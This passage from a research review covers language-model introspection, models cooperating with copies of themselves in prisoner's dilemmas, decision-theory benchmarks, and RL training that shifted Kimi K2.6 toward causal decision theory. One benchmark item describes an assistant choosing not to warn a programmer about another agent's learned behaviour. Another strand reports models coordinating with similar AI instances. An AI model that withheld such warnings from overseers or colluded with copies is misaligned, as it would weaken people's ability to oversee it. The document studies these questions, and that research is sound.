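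Meulemans and colleagues also describe how language models differ from their ideal agent, which updates its beliefs exactly on one unbroken history. Developers adjust a language model's weights in small steps on batches of separate episodes, and within a conversation the model adapts without any change to its weights. Nobody yet knows how to make such training reliably approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior. Reward training usually uses the predictor only as a starting point for the policy, then reinforces behavior that earned reward in the past. The convergence theorems cover agents that plan explicitly, not models that reason in words, so finding out what language models know about themselves requires experiments.

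### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Philosophers call this *privileged access*, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example to explain what introspection would require of a language model. The model's reports would have to depend on internal states that outsiders cannot see. Otherwise, it might describe itself correctly by drawing conclusions that anyone could draw from a record of its behaviour, or by repeating what people have written about language models.

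Researchers usually test a model's self-knowledge by comparing it with a second model that has the same evidence. They train both models on examples of the first model's behaviour, then ask each to predict what the first will do in new situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an early experiment of this kind, in which the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did.

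According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), critics offered a simpler explanation for why models predict themselves better than they predict other models. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. After the critics accounted for this similarity, they found no further advantage for self-prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and agrees that the advantage does not demonstrate awareness of the model's own processing. The critics' explanation implies that a model can use itself as a guide to similar models, which is encouraging for learning about copies.

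A newer test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found that models had no advantage over another model in judging claims about themselves. It trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about how their answers would change if the prompt were different. Each model learned from claims about itself and, separately, from claims about the other. Training on claims about itself made each model much better at judging new ones, even for prompts from a different source. But in each case the other model, trained on claims about the first, did equally well. The models had learned real facts about their own behaviour, but from evidence that was just as useful to another model. Larger models might still have an advantage.

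*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) compared models with a linear probe, a much simpler predictor that computes a weighted sum of the numbers that encode the prompt before the network processes it. The probe matched the models' own performance in the tests the paper examined, so answering correctly in those tests required no information about what happened inside the network.

Models have also tried to report their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick each word. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model wrote a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judged whether the temperature had been low or high. Other models judged the same sentence, given the same prompt. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the self-reports were no more accurate than the other models' guesses. When the prompt requested a "crazy" sentence, the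 model generally reported a high temperature regardless of the actual setting.

A model with access to its own probabilities should have done better. Suppose it gives one word a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1. The less likely word then appears about 1 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 19 percent of the time at 1.5. The model could have estimated the temperature from how often its unlikely words appeared, while an outsider would have had to guess the probabilities.

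Researchers can rule out that a model is repeating text it has read by giving it a trait that nobody has written about. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which researchers picked five random weights for the attributes of an option and trained a model on 5,000 choices that followed from them. The weights never appeared in the training data, so a model that stated them correctly could not have read them there. But an outsider could still infer them from a model's choices. A standard statistical analysis of new choices by two such models gave weights that correlated with the true ones at 0.84 and 0.87. A model's report would have to be more accurate than this kind of analysis to be evidence of privileged access.

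Models often fail to report what caused a particular answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes prompts containing multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. Models followed the pattern but generally gave other reasons for their answers. When researchers planted hints, models used them but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

Some evidence also supports privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when researchers train a network to interpret a model's internal activity, starting from that model usually works better than starting from a different one. The target model apparently already encodes much of what the interpreter needs. The critics' point about similarity may apply here too, since no other network is as similar to the target as a copy of itself.

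On the deflationary reading, a model describes itself by combining general knowledge about language models with patterns that anyone could find in its record. The evidence mostly supports this reading. But an agent can learn to predict itself from its own record without privileged access. If it relies instead on descriptions of earlier models, its predictions may be wrong wherever its own training has made it different from them.

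### Cooperating with a player described as similar

An agent that must recognise a copy from its behaviour needs to know what its own behaviour looks like. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written given texts and found that they failed systematically, with most scoring below 90 percent. If one text in ten is the model's own, it can score 90 percent by always answering "no".

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, researchers avoided this difficulty by stating the similarity. They told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was X percent similar to theirs, and that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points. An earlier wording, "you are X% similar to your opponent", had led models to interpret similarity in incompatible ways. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially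 every time when the prompt did not mention similarity. With a stated similarity, the results were:

| Model | Cooperation as similarity rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, becoming complete between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
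| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves throughout, with a slow rise |

Each rate comes from only ten samples, but variations on the experiment suggest that some models were calculating. With these payoffs, the evidential rule's threshold for cooperating is 50 percent similarity. Gemini, set to reason at length, switched sharply around that point. When the researchers added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other cooperated, the threshold fell to 20 percent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 10 and 30 percent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and the models' choices stayed qualitatively the same.

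The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. As similarity rose, more of it appealed to *superrationality*, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who reason alike should expect to reach the same decision. Such arguments appeared in up to 96 percent of cases, while concern for the players' combined payoff was rare. GPT-5.4 mini also recognised the correlation, but at 100 percent similarity it reasoned that both players would think alike and would therefore both defect. A causal agent that correctly predicts its copy would behave the same way.

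Other results suggest that some models responded to the word "similar" regardless of what the score measured. The researchers told models that the score came from a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas or personality. In two control conditions, the test was a series of random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. Random scores had little effect on DeepSeek and Gemma except at 100 percent, where one cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds. Three models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt described the players as "different" by the corresponding percentage, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero.

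The models could not check the score in these conditions. The researchers also measured similarity, using 150 questions from each of four tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers differed so much that pairs given the measured score nearly always defected. They averaged 1.02 points, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2.

The researchers then let each model read another model's answers and explanations, but not its own answers, before rating how similar the two models were. These ratings were much higher, and average earnings rose to 1.62. However, the ratings depended more on which model gave them than on which model was rated, so they are weak evidence of self-knowledge. The higher earnings do not show that the ratings were right either, since false beliefs about being copies can also sustain cooperation.

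*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, tested the effects of correlation and identity separately, using more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This matches the evidential rule and counts against the idea that models simply favour their own kind.

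Similarity may also affect play when the players have no information about it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* tested 276 pairs of models in eight games and found significantly more cooperation between models with more similar internal representations. The effect remained after controlling for other factors, such as differences in performance. Two models with the same cooperative habits would produce this result even without any information about each other.

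*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of learning a correlation by observation. Its language-model agents get no similarity score and have to infer how alike they are from the history of their interactions. In simple social dilemmas, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection, agents that plan optimally converge consistently to stable cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues propose that each agent treats its own deliberation as evidence about a partner that has behaved similarly. The agents are doing more than repeating a fact from the prompt, although their knowledge of game theory still comes from text.

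### Answers to Newcomb-like questions

Researchers also ask models about decision theory directly. One set of questions, DTBench, separately tests whether a model knows what each theory recommends and which recommendation it favours. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably, as earlier work with these questions had found.

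Cooper, a co-author of the question set, examined the answers on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. After setting aside some ambiguous items, Cooper thought that EDT and functional decision theory give the same answer on 13 of the remaining 17 questions, so a preference for functional decision theory cannot explain most of these disagreements. In one ambiguous item, discussed under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a programmer's assistant notices that a new agent will learn to behave as CDT recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same.

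### Training Kimi against copies of itself

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested whether training on games changes such attitudes in Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers wrote 32 one-round games in which Kimi plays another instance of itself that has the same prompt. They trained a small set of added weights for 70 steps, sampling 16 answers per game at each step. Each player's payoff was 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator lost 1 and the defector gained 2, or 10 in some games. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "twin" and "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably recognised the type of game.

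In one game, two market stalls each choose to hold or slash their prices. Before training had much effect, Kimi reasoned that it was effectively choosing for both stalls, and held its price. After training, it still noted that the other seller was the same model and would reason identically, but no longer treated this as a reason to cooperate. It concluded that slashing was better whatever the other seller did, and that its choice could not influence the other's.

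The change extended to general questions. When the researchers asked Kimi for its favourite decision theory, without suggesting any, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training as before it, in 1,000 samples. If that means 1,000 samples before training and 1,000 after, the reported level of statistical significance would fit a rise from about 10 percent to about 34 percent. In a more specific question, the researchers told Kimi that users of LessWrong, an internet forum, overwhelmingly favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT. CDT answers rose from 118 of 997 to 253 of 998, though most answers still favoured other theories.

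On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, Kimi switched 24 answers from evidential to causal decision theory and 2 the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved predictors and 8 several parties. Kimi still correctly answered just under 90 percent of the questions about what the theories recommend, so it had not forgotten them.

A commenter on the post doubted that any of this reveals what a model really prefers. The commenter argued that a model can play many characters with different opinions, and that it gives the answer it expects the questioner to want. Someone who asks about functional decision theory, for instance, is probably a fan of it. One of the experiment's results supports this reading. After training, Kimi called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 18 of 20 answers, up from none. But when asked whether LessWrong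 recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said "yes" in none of 20 answers, either before or after training.

The commenter's explanation does not account for the whole change, because the researchers asked identical questions before and after training. Any hint about the questioner was the same both times, so the training must have altered either Kimi's views or the character that tends to answer. The games rewarded defection but contained no arguments for CDT, and reasoning about dominant strategies became more common as defection did. Kimi had probably been trained on many texts that connect such reasoning with CDT, so its new opinion may combine a habit learned from reward with an association learned from text. None of these results show that Kimi knows how its behaviour has changed.

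Nor does defection by itself show that a model follows CDT. Two instances of Kimi have the same probability of cooperating, but the software draws their answers independently. What the evidential rule recommends therefore depends on how much the model already knows about that probability. With the payoffs 1, 0, 2 and −1, the expected values are:

| The model's belief about its probability of cooperating | Cooperate | Defect |
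|---|---|---|
| It is either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 |
| It could be anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| It is exactly 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the model can infer exactly what the copy will do from its own move. In the last row, its move tells it nothing more about the copy, as with a predictor that responds to a known policy. A model that learned its own habits precisely could therefore lose its evidential reason to cooperate with a copy, so the change in Kimi's stated opinions and reasoning is better evidence of a shift towards CDT than its moves are.

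The researchers present the experiment only as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They used one model and chose games and a scoring method that would make the effect easy to observe. They have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training, where the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker but the amount of training much larger. If developers instead reinforced each answer according to the pair's total reward, training would favour cooperation, because mutual cooperation would score 2, a mixed pair with the standard payoffs 1, and mutual defection 0. One reply to the post suggests that AI companies probably do something like this when they train agents to work in teams.
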